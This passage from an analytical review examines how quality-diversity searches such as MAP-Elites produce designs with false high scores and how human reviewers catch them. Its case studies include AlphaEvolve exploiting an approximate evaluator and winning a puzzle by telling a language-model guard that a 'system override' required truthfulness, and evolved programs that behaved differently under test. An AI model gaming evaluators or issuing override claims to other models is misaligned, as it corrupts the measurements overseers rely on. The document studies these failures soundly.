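"High privacy" still means a high value on the team's privacy measure, which is a stand-in for privacy itself, but the label makes this harder to notice. The team tested the system by requesting 100 designs for each of 243 combinations of labels and checking whether the measured values fell in the right ranges. No architect judged whether the layouts felt private, and the team did not evaluate the interactive use they had designed the system for.

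### Wind around two university campuses

*ARCH-Elites* (Galanos, Liapis and colleagues, 2021) mapped layouts for whole districts around the Harvard and MIT campuses. The search started from the existing buildings, swapped groups of them between parts of the district and changed their heights, but left university and public buildings unchanged. The score was density, or total floor area divided by site area. The two features were the share of open space calm enough to sit in and the area of open space where the wind would be dangerous to pedestrians, both in storm winds of 17 metres per second.

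A pre-trained surrogate model called InFraRed predicted the wind, so a run of 4,000 evaluations took a few hours, whereas one conventional wind-comfort study takes about a week.

| Average over all elites | Harvard, evolved | Harvard, existing | MIT, evolved | MIT, existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density (floor area / site area) | 0.91 | 0.81 | 1.40 | 1.49 |
| Comfortable open space, % | 77 | 84 | 54 | 60 |
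| Dangerous open space, m² | 2,303 | 218 | 2,799 | 357 |

Nearly all the elites, 97% for Harvard and 96% for MIT, had more dangerous space than the existing district. Galanos and colleagues attribute this to the extra open space in most of the new layouts. Another possible explanation is that the map shows layouts at every level of danger, as the architect asked. Its axis runs from 0 to 8,000 square metres of dangerous space in 20 columns of 400, and both existing districts fall in the first column. A search that filled the columns evenly would put 95% of its elites in the 19 more dangerous columns.

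The loss of comfort is harder to explain this way. The real Harvard district has a comfort level of 84%, and the map covers levels from 70% to 90%, so there was room for improvement. Yet only 5% of the elites were more comfortable than the real district. For MIT, the share was 0.3%.

An architect who wants a safe, dense district would look in the safest column, where a wrong prediction does the most harm. Suppose a very dense layout has 2,000 square metres of dangerous space but InFraRed predicts 300. The layout goes into the safest column and, because of its density, probably beats the layouts that belong there. Galanos and colleagues do not describe such a layout or report simulating the finished elites to look for one.

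Other work on wind relies even more on prediction. In *Efficient Quality Diversity Optimization of 3D Buildings through 2D Pre-optimization*, Hagg, Kliemank and Asteroth (2023) used two-dimensional airflow around a building's footprint to help predict the three-dimensional flow around the whole building. They simulated 16 buildings in three dimensions and produced 1,024 designs with low predicted wind nuisance, so at least 98% of those designs were never simulated in three dimensions.

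### Browsing a flattened archive

The housing archive has three features, but a screen can show only two at once. Gaier and colleagues therefore made a two-dimensional archive for each pair of features and put all the designs into each one. This made designs that had occupied separate cells compete for the same cell. The paper shows each of the three new archives four times, coloured by a different objective each time, giving the architect twelve maps to compare.

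These maps make it easy to see, for example, that layouts with fewer buildings had worse ventilation unless the façades were long. The architect can then select part of a map and look through its individual layouts and their values. In one selected row, layouts with the same open area had very different numbers of apartments. Those with more apartments had less natural ventilation, and the choice was roughly between a few thick buildings and several small ones.

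Flattening also hides designs. If each feature had ten intervals, a full archive would hold 1,000 layouts, but each flat map would have only 100 cells. The three maps together could show at most 300 layouts, so at least 700 would not appear. A layout that an architect would have liked may be missing because another with a different number of buildings scored slightly higher.

A flat map shows only the layouts that scored highest in their original cells and then again among the layouts stacked along the third feature, so the designs it hides are not a random sample. An error that inflates a layout's score helps it in both comparisons. A layout that exploits such an error is therefore more likely to appear on the flat map than an ordinary design from the full archive. This is an inference from the procedure, and nobody has measured the effect.

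Gaier and colleagues also draw a small petal-shaped chart of the objectives beside each layout, scaled from the lowest to the highest values in the archive. A full petal means the best value found, which may still be poor. One layout with a greatly overestimated score would stretch the scale and make correctly measured layouts look worse than they are.

### Looks before numbers

Gaier and colleagues write that architects who use such tools typically judge designs by eye first and examine performance only after picking out an interesting and varied set. They cite no count of how many architects work this way. As a result of this order, a plain layout with excellent ventilation may be dropped before anyone checks its performance, and an architect can question an implausibly good noise figure only if the layout was attractive enough to be shortlisted.

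Pictures can change which design people choose. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) asked 156 students, 29 of them drone hobbyists and the rest from an engineering course, to pick the best of several computer-generated drones. The students saw the same drones as pictures, as performance figures, and as both together. In the problem with two drones, 155 chose the odd-looking one when they had only the figures. When they could also see the drones, 55 of them switched to the conventional one, although its figures were worse.

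Among the students who explained their choices, one wrote of the drone with the best statistics, "I don't think it would actually work in real life". Others ruled out asymmetrical drones because they expected shorter hover times, harder maintenance or more expensive parts. An expert might give reasons like these for rejecting an exploit, but so might someone who simply dislikes unfamiliar shapes.

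The experiment cannot separate the two, because Xu and colleagues counted a choice as correct when it matched the best design by simulated performance and cost. A student who spotted a real weakness that the simulator had missed would be marked wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that tools might show numbers first and pictures later, the reverse of the order that Gaier and colleagues describe. Showing numbers first should reduce bias against unusual designs, but it may not help anyone notice a flawed score, since a person who sees only the numbers has nothing else to judge by.

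### Why architects turn layouts down

Published accounts of real projects explain how software generated the options in much more detail than why people rejected them. Autodesk used a genetic algorithm to generate over 30,000 layouts for the exhibition hall of its 2017 conference in Las Vegas. It scored them on "buzz", the amount and distribution of busy areas, and on "exposure", the closeness of booths to those areas. According to Autodesk's *Generative Design for Architectural Space Planning*, the designer and the main stakeholders inspected some of the high-scoring layouts and refined a few by hand. The article shows three refined designs and the final one, but gives no reason for rejecting any of the others.

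Autodesk's *Hands-on with Project Rediscover* lists six measures for the company's Toronto office: preferences for neighbours, preferences for work style, buzz, productivity, daylight and views. It acknowledges that the experience of a space is hard to measure. In BrainStation's *Autodesk's New Toronto Office Displays Algorithm-Driven Generative Design*, Autodesk's Kurtenbach recalls a first meeting where he mistook eight families of designs for eight single designs. The team eventually generated 10,000 possibilities and, he says, "selected the best from that". BrainStation also lists visual distractions among the measures; this is presumably how the team estimated productivity, although a desk facing a blank wall would score well on it.

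Both projects used ordinary optimisation, not quality-diversity archives. In both, the designers kept working after making their choice. Gaier and colleagues expect this too, and say that architects rarely use generated designs unchanged. An architect who moves a building to improve a view may also remove a flaw that the score missed, or introduce a new one. The stored scores describe the layout before the change, so someone has to recalculate them.

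*Development and applications of Generative AI in architectural design studios* (2026) reports that participants in a design studio found AI outputs incomplete and doubted their accuracy, which made them reluctant to let AI replace human judgement. The sample was small, and the doubts were about the tools in general.

Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026), in *FLOORA*, come closest to recording faults in layouts that descend from an archive. They trained language models on floor plans derived originally from TileGPT's quality-diversity data. Before human correction, the models' plans had recurring problems with circulation (how people move through the building), the placement of cores, the proportions of apartments, geometry and labels. Practising architects then rated and ranked four plans at a time for the same building outline and edited the best one, which produced 10,000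 corrected examples and 90,000 comparisons.

Two of those problems resemble gaps in the earlier housing map, which had no measure of circulation and no test of a core except its distance from the apartments. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues blame the simplified patterns in the synthetic data, so the original archive may have had the same weaknesses. But the team also rescaled the layouts and added new ones made by a model, which could have introduced the faults. A ranking doesn't record why an architect put one plan below another. The edits are more informative because they show what the architect changed.

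Researchers usually judge floor-plan generators by "Compatibility", which compares the connections between rooms in a plan with those the user requested but ignores the rooms' shapes. In *Where Generated Floor Plans Stop*, Shao (2026) added a check on room proportions, which architects care about, and set its limits so that 5% of real, built apartments would fail. Of the plans from House-GAN++, a neural-network generator, that the software could read and rebuild, 33.7% failed. For House-GAN++ and its predecessor House-GAN, Compatibility barely predicted which plans would pass the full set of checks. Given one plan that passed and one that failed, choosing by Compatibility would find the passing plan between 43% and 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

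Plans from the older House-GAN also failed often, but real apartments failed just as often when Shao redrew them in House-GAN's format. The format caused these failures, much as one encoding made large curved vehicle shells look worse than they were.

These generators do not build archives, and the check is a program, so the result does not measure architects' detection rate. The check also produces false alarms by design. It rejects one apartment that was actually built because the kitchen is 1.30 metres wide and 4.57 metres long. Shao did not test whether the rejected rooms would be hard to furnish or whether architects would also reject them.

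## Which exploits a reviewer can see, and what rejecting one achieves

A reviewer can judge a design in the archive by looking at its picture, comparing its score with its neighbours' scores, running it in a better simulator, building and testing it, or using knowledge of the job that the score leaves out. The source of the false score determines which of these methods exposes an exploit.

| Source of the false score | What can reveal it | What will probably miss it |
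|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | A run of the simulator that the surrogate imitates | The picture, since an overrated design can look ordinary |
| Simulator | A value beyond a known limit, a different solver, a physical test | The same simulator run again |
| Goal missing from the score | The picture, if the viewer knows the goal | A more accurate calculation of the same score |
| Encoding | A second map made with another encoding | Any check of a single design |

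Reported cases support most of this table, though none involves a working designer choosing from a finished archive. For the largest collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers who use evolutionary search, the family that includes MAP-Elites, for stories of surprising results. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. The collection includes only exploits that somebody noticed, so it shows how people catch exploits but not what share they catch. The same is true of AI developers' published accounts of their own searches.

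### Surrogate errors and lucky scores

Running the simulator on a chosen design exposes a surrogate's error, and some researchers require this check. Ajwani, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Learning-Guided Discovery of Extremal Geometric Constructions*, search for arrangements of squares and rectangles that are as hard as possible for certain algorithms. They use surrogates only to rank candidates, and some of the surrogates are crude statistics that never solve the problem. An exact solver outside the search recomputes every score they report. They ran 81 versions of the search and audited the best arrangement from each, and the audit confirmed all 81 scores.

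The rule keeps a surrogate's incorrect values out of the results. Like re-simulating a SAIL design, it does not recover good candidates that the surrogate underrated. In aerodynamics, the simulator's own errors would also remain, because there is no exact solver.

Luck can inflate a score too. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program, producing an archive of agents that are scored on samples of programming tasks. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 Polyglot benchmark tasks that guided the search, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both (14.0% and 14.2%), so the sample was probably not much easier. With 50 tasks, luck alone can move a score by six or seven percentage points, and picking the top scorer favours agents that were lucky.

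The team also tested each winning agent on a benchmark that was not used to evolve it. The agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent and 50.0% for the agent evolved on SWE-bench itself, so some of the improvement carries over. Somebody would have to read the code to tell how much of the rest is genuine specialisation and how much depends on quirks of the tasks, because the scores don't separate the two. The team monitored the code changes and reports no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, but code that exploits a benchmark need not look malicious.

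### Simulator errors

In 1997 Robert Feldt caught a simulator error because his search succeeded too quickly. He was evolving control software for the cables that stop aircraft when they land on a carrier, and he expected this to take many generations. Almost at once the search returned nearly perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers. According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt suspected the physics simulator after finding no visible bug in the search algorithm. Some solutions produced forces too large for the computer to store, so the number overflowed to zero. The simulator then recorded no strain on the aircraft or the pilot and awarded a perfect score.

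Feldt had a firm expectation of how hard the problem was, but a designer looking at a map of unfamiliar vehicle shells may have no idea how low the drag can go.

A proven limit on the score helps a reviewer spot an exploit more reliably than an expectation does. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried 67 mathematical problems with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. The first problem they attempted was to find a function that maximizes a certain ratio. Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio cannot exceed 0.411, and the best known function reached 0.37. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function and an impossibly high score, because the evaluator only approximated the areas under curves.

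Such an approximation can fail. Suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 by averaging its height at ten points. If the curve has height 1 everywhere except for a spike of height 11 and width 0.001 at one of those points, the estimate is 2, but the true area is 1.01.

Any score above 0.411 had to be false. A false score of 0.39 would have looked like a new record, and only a more careful calculation could have exposed it.

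Chemists have limits like this as well. In *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties*, Mashak, Schrum and Alexander (2026) used MAP-Elites and several other algorithms to look for molecules that could control light in electronic devices. Their main score is a ratio describing how a molecule responds to strong electric fields. One molecule had a ratio of over 70,000, which violates a limit from quantum theory. Another had an energy of +668,405 hartrees per atom, although the value should be negative. The software had failed on highly strained molecules. The team noticed some of these errors only after the experiments were over, and removed the molecules from the analysis. It kept molecules with ratios in the thousands, which it considers implausible, because they break no physical law.

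Comparing neighbours does not help when an error raises every candidate's score. In one test of GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores together. One of them had deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the test then gave every candidate full marks. The researchers inspected the repaired programs and found them still broken. The sudden jump in scores was the clue in this case, but a finished map does not show when its scores jumped.

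Exploits are easier for a reviewer to spot when they are movements the reviewer can watch. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some scored nearly ten times better than expected. He watched them and saw tall poles with heavy heads that toppled over and swung their feet into the air. Karl Sims's simulated swimmers twitched small body parts very fast. The simulator approximated motion in time steps, and with such fast movements the errors added up and propelled the swimmers. Most people know what jumping and swimming look like, so they can recognize that something is wrong in these cases. A still picture of an airfoil gives a reviewer much less evidence of an exploit.

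Even a physical test only shows how a design behaves under the conditions tested. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit directly on a reconfigurable chip, without a simulator, to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. The circuit worked perfectly in his laboratory and would have passed another test on the same bench, but it depended on the temperature there and on that chip's manufacturing quirks. When he disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit, the circuit worked less well, apparently because those parts had been influencing it electromagnetically.

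### Goals the reviewer has to supply

A search for lens systems found a design that beat two supposedly optimal families by a factor of two. It met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. A more accurate optical calculation would not have revealed the problem, but a reviewer who glanced at the dimensions would see it. The reviewer could miss it, though, in a thumbnail scaled to fit a cell of a map.

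Whether reviewers spot an exploit also depends on how well they know the domain. Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues used evolutionary search to infer the arrangement of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, and were delighted with the high scores. An expert then looked at the same layouts and found chaotic piles of angular rocks that nobody with any experience of seismic data would accept. The team had missed the problem because they did not know what real rock layers look like.

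The molecules that Mashak and colleagues present as promising may include an uncaught exploit of this kind. They wanted stable molecules and used total energy per atom as a proxy for stability, with lower values counted as better. Most of that energy comes from the individual atoms, however they are bonded. A carbon atom contributes about −38 hartrees, a nitrogen atom −54 and an oxygen atom −75, so molecules containing more oxygen tend to score better. One example, made mostly of oxygen and nitrogen, scores −65.67 even though it includes a chain of three oxygen atoms, which tends to break apart easily. Another, made mostly of carbon and nitrogen, scores −46.10. Both values are about what the mix of atoms alone would give.

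This is an inference from standard atomic energies, not a result from the paper. The team says it has not yet assessed how useful the molecules are. If the inference is right, a chemist could spot the problem in the structural formula, but repeating the calculation would give the same −65.67.

Sometimes a design should also perform well under conditions that the score ignores, and a computer can test it under those conditions. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a way to tile square grids of every size, but scored its programs only on sizes that are perfect squares, such as 25 and 36. One program was optimal on those sizes but erratic on others, which the team found by running it on all of them. An airfoil scored at a single speed needs the same kind of check at other speeds.

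A reviewer can also reject a design without knowing whether it was an exploit. Peter Bentley evolved car shapes in a simulated wind tunnel for his doctorate in the 1990s. In *Six Generative Design Pitfalls to Avoid*, Bentley (2023) recalls that the first rear spoiler looked like two large rabbit ears. He kept the rest of the car fixed, asked for an alternative, and got a clean-looking spoiler. He calls the ears bizarre but does not say how well they scored or whether they would have worked, so he may have rejected either an exploit or a sound spoiler. He may also have been applying a legitimate goal that the score lacked, such as making the car look appealing.

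### Gaps that the encoding leaves

Checking designs one at a time cannot reveal what an encoding left out, as the two encodings of the velomobile shell showed for curvature. Ajwani and colleagues describe a case where the omission affects the best achievable score.

One of their problems concerns rectangles packed into a box. Someone has to separate them by cutting straight across the box, and then straight across each piece. A cut destroys every rectangle it passes through, and the score is the smallest share of rectangles that any full sequence of cuts can destroy. An encoding that built each packing around a spiral of seven rectangles, which resists such cuts, never scored above 27% in nine versions of the search. The best packing scored 33% and came from an encoding that started with plain, easily separated squares.

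Someone who saw only the spiral results might have thought 27% was the limit, even though every score was correct. The team ran each version only once, so luck may explain part of the difference.

Bentley thinks designers should use this kind of bias on purpose. Every encoding makes some forms easier to reach than others, and he recommends favouring desirable ones, for example by using an encoding that produces mostly designs that meet the constraints. This makes the search easier, but it also means a reviewer needs to know which forms the encoding rarely produces, since the map cannot show them.

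### Odd designs that turned out to be sound

A reviewer who rejected jagged functions on sight would have caught AlphaEvolve's false solutions to its first problem, but would also have discarded some of its best genuine results. In a related problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve reduced the record from 1.50992 to 1.5032 with a jagged function. In another, where higher is better, it raised the best published value from 0.901564 to 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps, so irregular that it is hard to plot. Georgiev and colleagues restricted these searches to functions with a fixed number of flat steps, which leave no room for spikes between or on the evaluator's sampling points.

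MAP-Elites produced one of the best-known odd designs when a team was mapping walking patterns for a six-legged robot. The six features were the share of time each foot touches the ground. The researchers expected the cell for zero contact on all six feet to stay empty, but MAP-Elites filled it. The video shows the simulated robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows. This gait satisfied both the score and the features, at least in simulation.

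Babak Hodjat's team became suspicious of a program that routed signals correctly with fewer rules than the task seemed to require. They expected to find a bug in the scoring, so they tested the program on every possible input, and it passed. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them. The solution works on that software but might fail on a version that evaluates rules in a different order.

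Some odd designs have also worked well in physical form. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and many of them spun their way there instead of steering. Spinning looked inefficient, but it worked at high speeds where the textbook solution failed and coped better with differences between individual robots. The spinning robots also got stuck in corners less often. Bentley built one of the tables he had evolved after a panel of professors told him a computer could not design one, and he was still using it in his living room in 2023.

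Oddness is an even weaker sign of an exploit in an archive than elsewhere, because the search deliberately fills cells with unusual combinations of features. In an invented example, 10 of 100 designs are exploits. Eight of those look odd, and so do 36 of the 90 sound designs. A reviewer who rejects every odd design catches 80% of the exploits but also rejects 40% of the sound designs. Only 8 of the 44 rejected designs are exploits, so oddness is a better reason to check a design than to reject it.

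### What remains in the cell after a rejection

If a reviewer correctly identifies an exploit and rejects it, there may be nothing to replace it, because the archive holds only one design per cell. In this example, again with invented numbers, three designs arrive in the same cell one after another.

| Design | Computed score | What it should score | In the cell afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 50 | 50 | U |
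| V | 70 | 40 | V |
| W | 58 | 58 | V |

V is the worst of the three and the only one the reviewer sees. Rejecting V avoids a bad choice but leaves the cell empty. The algorithm has already discarded U and W, so even a reviewer who detected every exploit could not recover W.

The designer can look in neighbouring cells for a shell with slightly more volume or less curvature. This works if the cells are narrow and V's flaw is rare. But elites are also the parents of new designs, so the neighbours may have inherited V's flaw. W never entered the archive and left no offspring.

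Georgiev and colleagues saw a sound solution lose to an exploit in much this way. They gave AlphaEvolve a logic puzzle in which a program questions guards, some of whom lie, and then opens one of three doors. The best door hides $110. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors. AlphaEvolve found a logically perfect strategy, but it won only $83 on average because its convoluted questions confused the cheap models. A later program won $110 every time by telling the guard that a system override was in effect and that the guard must tell the truth. Anyone who reads that question can see the trick, but the score ranked the program above the logically sound one.

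In the molecule search, the examples that Mashak and colleagues describe as promising have ratios of 129 and 134. In a cell that ranks molecules by that ratio alone, both would rank below any molecule with an implausible ratio in the thousands.

### Keeping the runners-up

The simplest remedy is to store two designs per cell, so that V and W both survive and a reviewer who rejects V can take W. But mutating a successful exploit tends to produce near copies of it. If mutations of V score 69 and 71, V or its mutants fill both places and W is lost again. The runners-up therefore have to differ from the winner in some way that matters.

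Mashak and colleagues tested an algorithm that does this, MOME (Multi-Objective MAP-Elites). Each cell keeps a Pareto front, so a newcomer removes an existing design only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose the cell also records stability, where higher is better, and V scores 2, W scores 6 and U scores 5. W removes U, but V and W both stay because each is better than the other on one objective. If V's stability were 7, V would remove both of the others, and a reviewer who rejected V would again be left with nothing. MOME therefore protects a sound design only when the exploit scores worse than it on another measured objective.

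On a fine grid, MOME found the widest variety of molecules with good trade-offs, although its best values on the main ratio were middling. MOME also gives the reviewer more to review, which is why the T-DominO housing maps don't use it.

The software could also log every design the search has scored and show only the elites. When a reviewer rejects V, it would look up the next best design for that cell, which is W. Mashak and colleagues similarly rebuilt archives after the runs from the full stream of molecules, but they did so to compare algorithms that keep no archive of their own. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. An airfoil run of SAIL scores nearly a million candidates with ten parameters each, which would take up less than 100 megabytes. However, the log returns W only as it was when the search discarded it, without the improvements its descendants might have brought.

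The archive in *Darwin Godel Machine* keeps weaker agents and records which agent descended from which. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their parents. If a reviewer found that an agent was gaming the benchmark, they could use this record to go back to the version before the offending change and find every descendant that might have inherited it.

### Correcting the score and searching again

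If the score had given V its proper 40, V would never have displaced U, and W would have taken the cell with 58 and become a parent. A new search with a corrected score can therefore find better designs than any log contains. But correcting the score demands more of the reviewer than rejecting V does, because someone has to work out what is wrong rather than just suspect that something is.

Sometimes this is easy. In an experiment on learning, simulated animals had to find out which objects were food and which were poison. The best neural networks ignored the objects almost completely. A closer look showed that food and poison always alternated, so the networks only had to reverse their last result. The researchers solved the problem by putting the objects in random order.

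In other cases the corrected score can also be exploited. William Punch worked with physicists on a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms on the same point. The physicists changed their model to forbid this, but the next results broke another law of physics, and the physicists then ended the collaboration. Krcah's toppling poles appeared only after he had corrected an earlier score that rewarded tall towers that did not move.

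Charles Ofria was evolving self-copying programs and wanted to remove every mutant that copied itself faster than its parent, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment. The programs evolved to stop copying when they received the test inputs, and so they passed. When he made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, programs evolved that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some of them still passed. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment.

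Each new attempt requires another search. For the velomobile shells, this takes over a day of simulations if the correction changes the drag calculation. A correction that depends only on the shape, such as a minimum amount of room for the rider, takes far less computation because the existing drag results remain valid and the surrogate can reuse them.

Bentley's repair of the car was a smaller version of the same remedy. He kept the parts he liked and searched again only for the spoiler. At the time he felt he had cheated, because he thought the system should produce the whole design without help. After years of working with architects and other designers, he now argues that software should let people change or fix any part of a design at any stage, since requirements often change. A partial search still relies on the old score. If the simulated wind tunnel had overrated the rabbit ears,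 it could have overrated the clean spoiler too, and a spoiler that looks normal gives the designer less reason to check.

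## What experiments with human choosers have measured

Anecdotes about exploits that people caught cannot show how many they missed. An experimenter could measure this by putting known exploits into an archive and counting how many of them reviewers reject. Researchers who study people working with generated designs have instead mostly measured how long people work, how well the results score, how varied the results are, and what reasons people give for their choices.

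### A car game with four galleries

In the largest of these studies, *Does mapping elites illuminate search spaces* (2024), Walton, Evans and colleagues released a game called the Genetic Car Designer to the public on a games website. They collected data for a month in August and September 2022, and most of their participants came from Reddit. The player designs a two-dimensional car to travel as far as possible in 30 seconds, while an evolutionary algorithm works on the same problem, testing 12 cars at a time.

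Players can draw cars in an editor, retest existing cars, or pick cars as parents for the next generation. They can find existing cars in four galleries. Three are MAP-Elites archives with 12 cells each, arranged by the average speed of the wheels, their average radius, or the car's geometry (how far its corners lie from the centre of mass). The fourth, the control, shows cars picked at random from all those tested so far.

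The team kept 808 sessions after removing invalid data. Players only watched in half of these sessions, submitted cars from the editor alone in 36%, and also selected cars from the galleries in 14%. The team measured improvement as the percentage by which a session's best car beat the best car of its first, random generation.

| Sessions | Average length, minutes | Average improvement, % |
|---|---|---|
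| Player only watched | 7.3 | 124 |
| Active player, opened no gallery | 9.4 | 197 |
| Active player, opened at least one gallery | 22.5 | 373 |

Among the active players, those who opened a gallery played significantly longer and improved their cars significantly more. But players chose whether to open one, and those who enjoy the game probably play longer and open more menus. A longer session also gives the algorithm more time to find a good car. Dividing average improvement by average playing time gives about 17 percentage points per minute for players who opened a gallery and 21 for those who did not. This comparison is rough because improvement tends to slow during a session, but it gives no sign that the galleries helped players improve their cars faster.

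The table also can't be used to compare MAP-Elites with random suggestions, because it counts players who opened only the random gallery as having opened a gallery. For that comparison, the team looked at the 14% of sessions in which players selected cars from the galleries.

| Gallery | Share of selections, % | Share of time, % | Correlation of time with improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.9 | 3.2 | 0.16 |
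| MAP-Elites, geometry | 15.0 | 3.4 | 0.24 |
| MAP-Elites, wheel speed | 23.2 | 6.3 | 0.32 |
| MAP-Elites, wheel radius | 17.3 | 3.6 | 0.36 |

Players selected more cars from each MAP-Elites gallery than from the random one, but did not spend significantly more time in the MAP-Elites galleries. The selection counts are hard to interpret because the galleries showed different numbers of distinct cars over a session. Time spent correlated significantly with improvement for the speed and radius galleries but not for the random one. However, the team reports no test of whether those correlations differ.

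### Twelve engineering students in a laboratory

The team then ran a smaller study that removed some of these problems. The 12 participants were Swansea University students who had or were working towards an engineering degree. Everyone had the same course, the same starting cars and 40 generations. They had only two galleries, the random one and the MAP-Elites one for geometry, under the labels "Insights 1" and "Insights 2". The study was double-blind, so neither the participant nor the researcher knew which gallery was which.

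Nine of the 12 participants spent more time in the MAP-Elites gallery than in the random one. Nine selected at least one car from a gallery, and all nine selected more from MAP-Elites. Neither time nor selections correlated significantly with how much the cars improved. But with 12 people, a correlation has to be nearly 0.6 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The team had also picked the MAP-Elites gallery whose selection rate in the field was closest to the random gallery's, to reduce the bias from different numbers of distinct cars. This may also have made a real difference harder to find.

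Four participants thought MAP-Elites worked better overall, five preferred the random gallery and three had mixed views. Of the five who preferred the random gallery, three had still selected more cars from MAP-Elites. When asked which gallery they would trust more for recommendations, five participants chose MAP-Elites, five chose the random gallery and two chose neither. Some participants found poor cars useful because they wanted to learn what makes a car fail, and a gallery of elites contains fewer poor cars.

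The participants' comments on how they decided are more relevant to the question of exploits. Seven of the 12 said they relied on the score, and two mentioned the car's appearance. One described the work as "Simply looking for the highest values." Nine trusted the results, two had reservations and one did not trust them. A participant who looked only for high values would have picked a car that scored well through a fault in the simulation, though the team did not test this inference.

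The galleries also made such a fault harder to see, because they showed each car as a still image from the end of its run, while the live view showed cars moving. A player who wanted to watch a car from the gallery had to run it again.

### The impossible cars

The game probably also produced some exploits. Walton and colleagues calculated the greatest distance a car could travel and deleted every session with a higher final score. They attribute these scores to errors in the physics simulation or to players who tampered with the software. The same kind of simulation error propelled Sims's twitching swimmers.

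Deleting these sessions was reasonable for a study of engagement, but they might have shown whether players noticed an impossible car, kept breeding from it, or stopped trusting the game. The limit also catches only the most extreme errors. A car that used a fault to travel twice as far as it should, but stayed under the limit, would count as an improvement in design quality.

A huge improvement doesn't prove an exploit either, because the starting score may have been very low. The largest improvement in the data is 13,241%. From the weakest first generation, whose best score was 2.95, an improvement of that size would give a score of about 394, which is less than the 467 a car scored in the luckiest first generation.

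The team planted no exploits in either study, and nobody had to make a final choice from a finished archive. Players picked cars while the search was running, and each session's result was its highest-scoring car, whether or not the player would have chosen it.

### Two abstracts from the same data

In the abstract of the 2024 version, Walton and colleagues wrote that neither study gave convincing evidence that MAP-Elites suggestions help the design process more than random ones. In September 2025 they posted a rewritten version, *From Metrics to Meaning*, and wrote in its abstract that MAP-Elites galleries led to significantly greater engagement and better designs.

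Both versions report the same data, including the 808 sessions, the 12 students and the averages. The main change is which comparison the abstract puts first. The 2024 abstract first compares MAP-Elites suggestions with random ones, and later reports that people who viewed suggestions were more engaged and made better cars. The 2025 abstract compares only viewing galleries with not viewing them, and describes the galleries as generated by MAP-Elites. In the text of the 2025 version, Walton and colleagues still conclude that neither kind of gallery is necessarily more valuable than the other.

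They also renamed their measures. Session length, which they used to measure engagement in 2024, became "cognitive engagement", the number of selections became "behavioural engagement", and the students' opinions became evidence of "emotional engagement". Session length is a doubtful measure of attention in this game because each simulation starts automatically when the last one ends, so a session can run for an hour with nobody watching.

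The 2025 version adds a statistical test of the students' answers about the two galleries. The answers did not differ significantly from an even split on any question, even at a lenient 10% threshold. Walton and colleagues also now suggest that the link between gallery use and better cars in the field may come from longer sessions, because the link did not appear in the laboratory, where every session had the same length.

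Other changes in the 2025 version make the case for the galleries look stronger than it was. Players who selected cars from a gallery improved their cars by 420% on average, against 243% for those who used only the editor. The 2024 version reports that this difference was not significant (the 420% has a standard error of 140). The 2025 version omits this and reports that the gallery sessions had the highest improvement. In 2024 the team declined to draw a conclusion from the larger number of selections from MAP-Elites galleries because the numbers of distinct cars differed, but in 2025 they used it as evidence that the galleries differ in usefulness. They also called diversity the only difference between the two kinds of gallery, but MAP-Elites keeps the highest-scoring car in each cell, so players may have preferred its cars for their better scores.

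Swansea University's press release *Can AI make us more creative* (2025) goes further than the studies, quoting Walton as saying that people who were shown AI-generated suggestions spent longer on the task, produced better designs and felt more involved. The field study did not assign anyone to see suggestions or go without them, and it did not record how players felt. The laboratory study did record this, but everyone in it had galleries, so there was no group to compare them with.

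### Working with and without a design tool

At MIT, 34 people completed one design task with a generative design tool and one without. Each task had a goal that a computer could score and another, about appearance, that only a person could judge. *The effect of targeting both quantitative and qualitative objectives in generative design* (Saadi, Chong and Yang, 2024) reports that the designs made with the tool varied more in appearance and covered more of the range of possible trade-offs.

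The abstract of that article omits how well the designs met the numerical goal. Saadi (2024) reports in the abstract of a doctoral thesis, which appears to describe the same experiment, that the designs people made without the tool performed significantly better. Saadi calls this counterintuitive, since the tool is supposed to handle the numerical goal. For this group, the tool increased variety but lowered performance.

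Participants also said they could concentrate on appearance because they had delegated the numerical goal to the tool. Saadi and colleagues see this as a benefit because it frees attention for goals the tool does not cover. It might also make exploits easier to miss, because designers who delegate the numerical goal have less reason to question the tool's figures. Neither abstract mentions planting errors or measuring how often participants checked those figures.

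### Choosing among five bicycle brackets

Goldstein, Li and colleagues, in *Uncovering Generative Design Rationale in the Undergraduate Classroom*, studied a task closer to the final choice, though with only five designs. Students on an introductory course had to imagine that software had generated five brackets for hanging a bicycle on a wall. They saw pictures and a table of properties, and picked the best starting point for further design. The assignment earned extra credit, and 19 of the 80 students did it. The student numbers below are calculated from the published percentages.

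| Bracket | Material | Relative cost | Mass, kg | Safety factor | Students who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stainless steel | 6.60 | 4.5 | 67.5 | 1 |
| 2 | Aluminium | 3.14 | 1.5 | 43.5 | 7 |
| 3 | ABS plastic | 1.01 | 0.6 | 8 | 2 |
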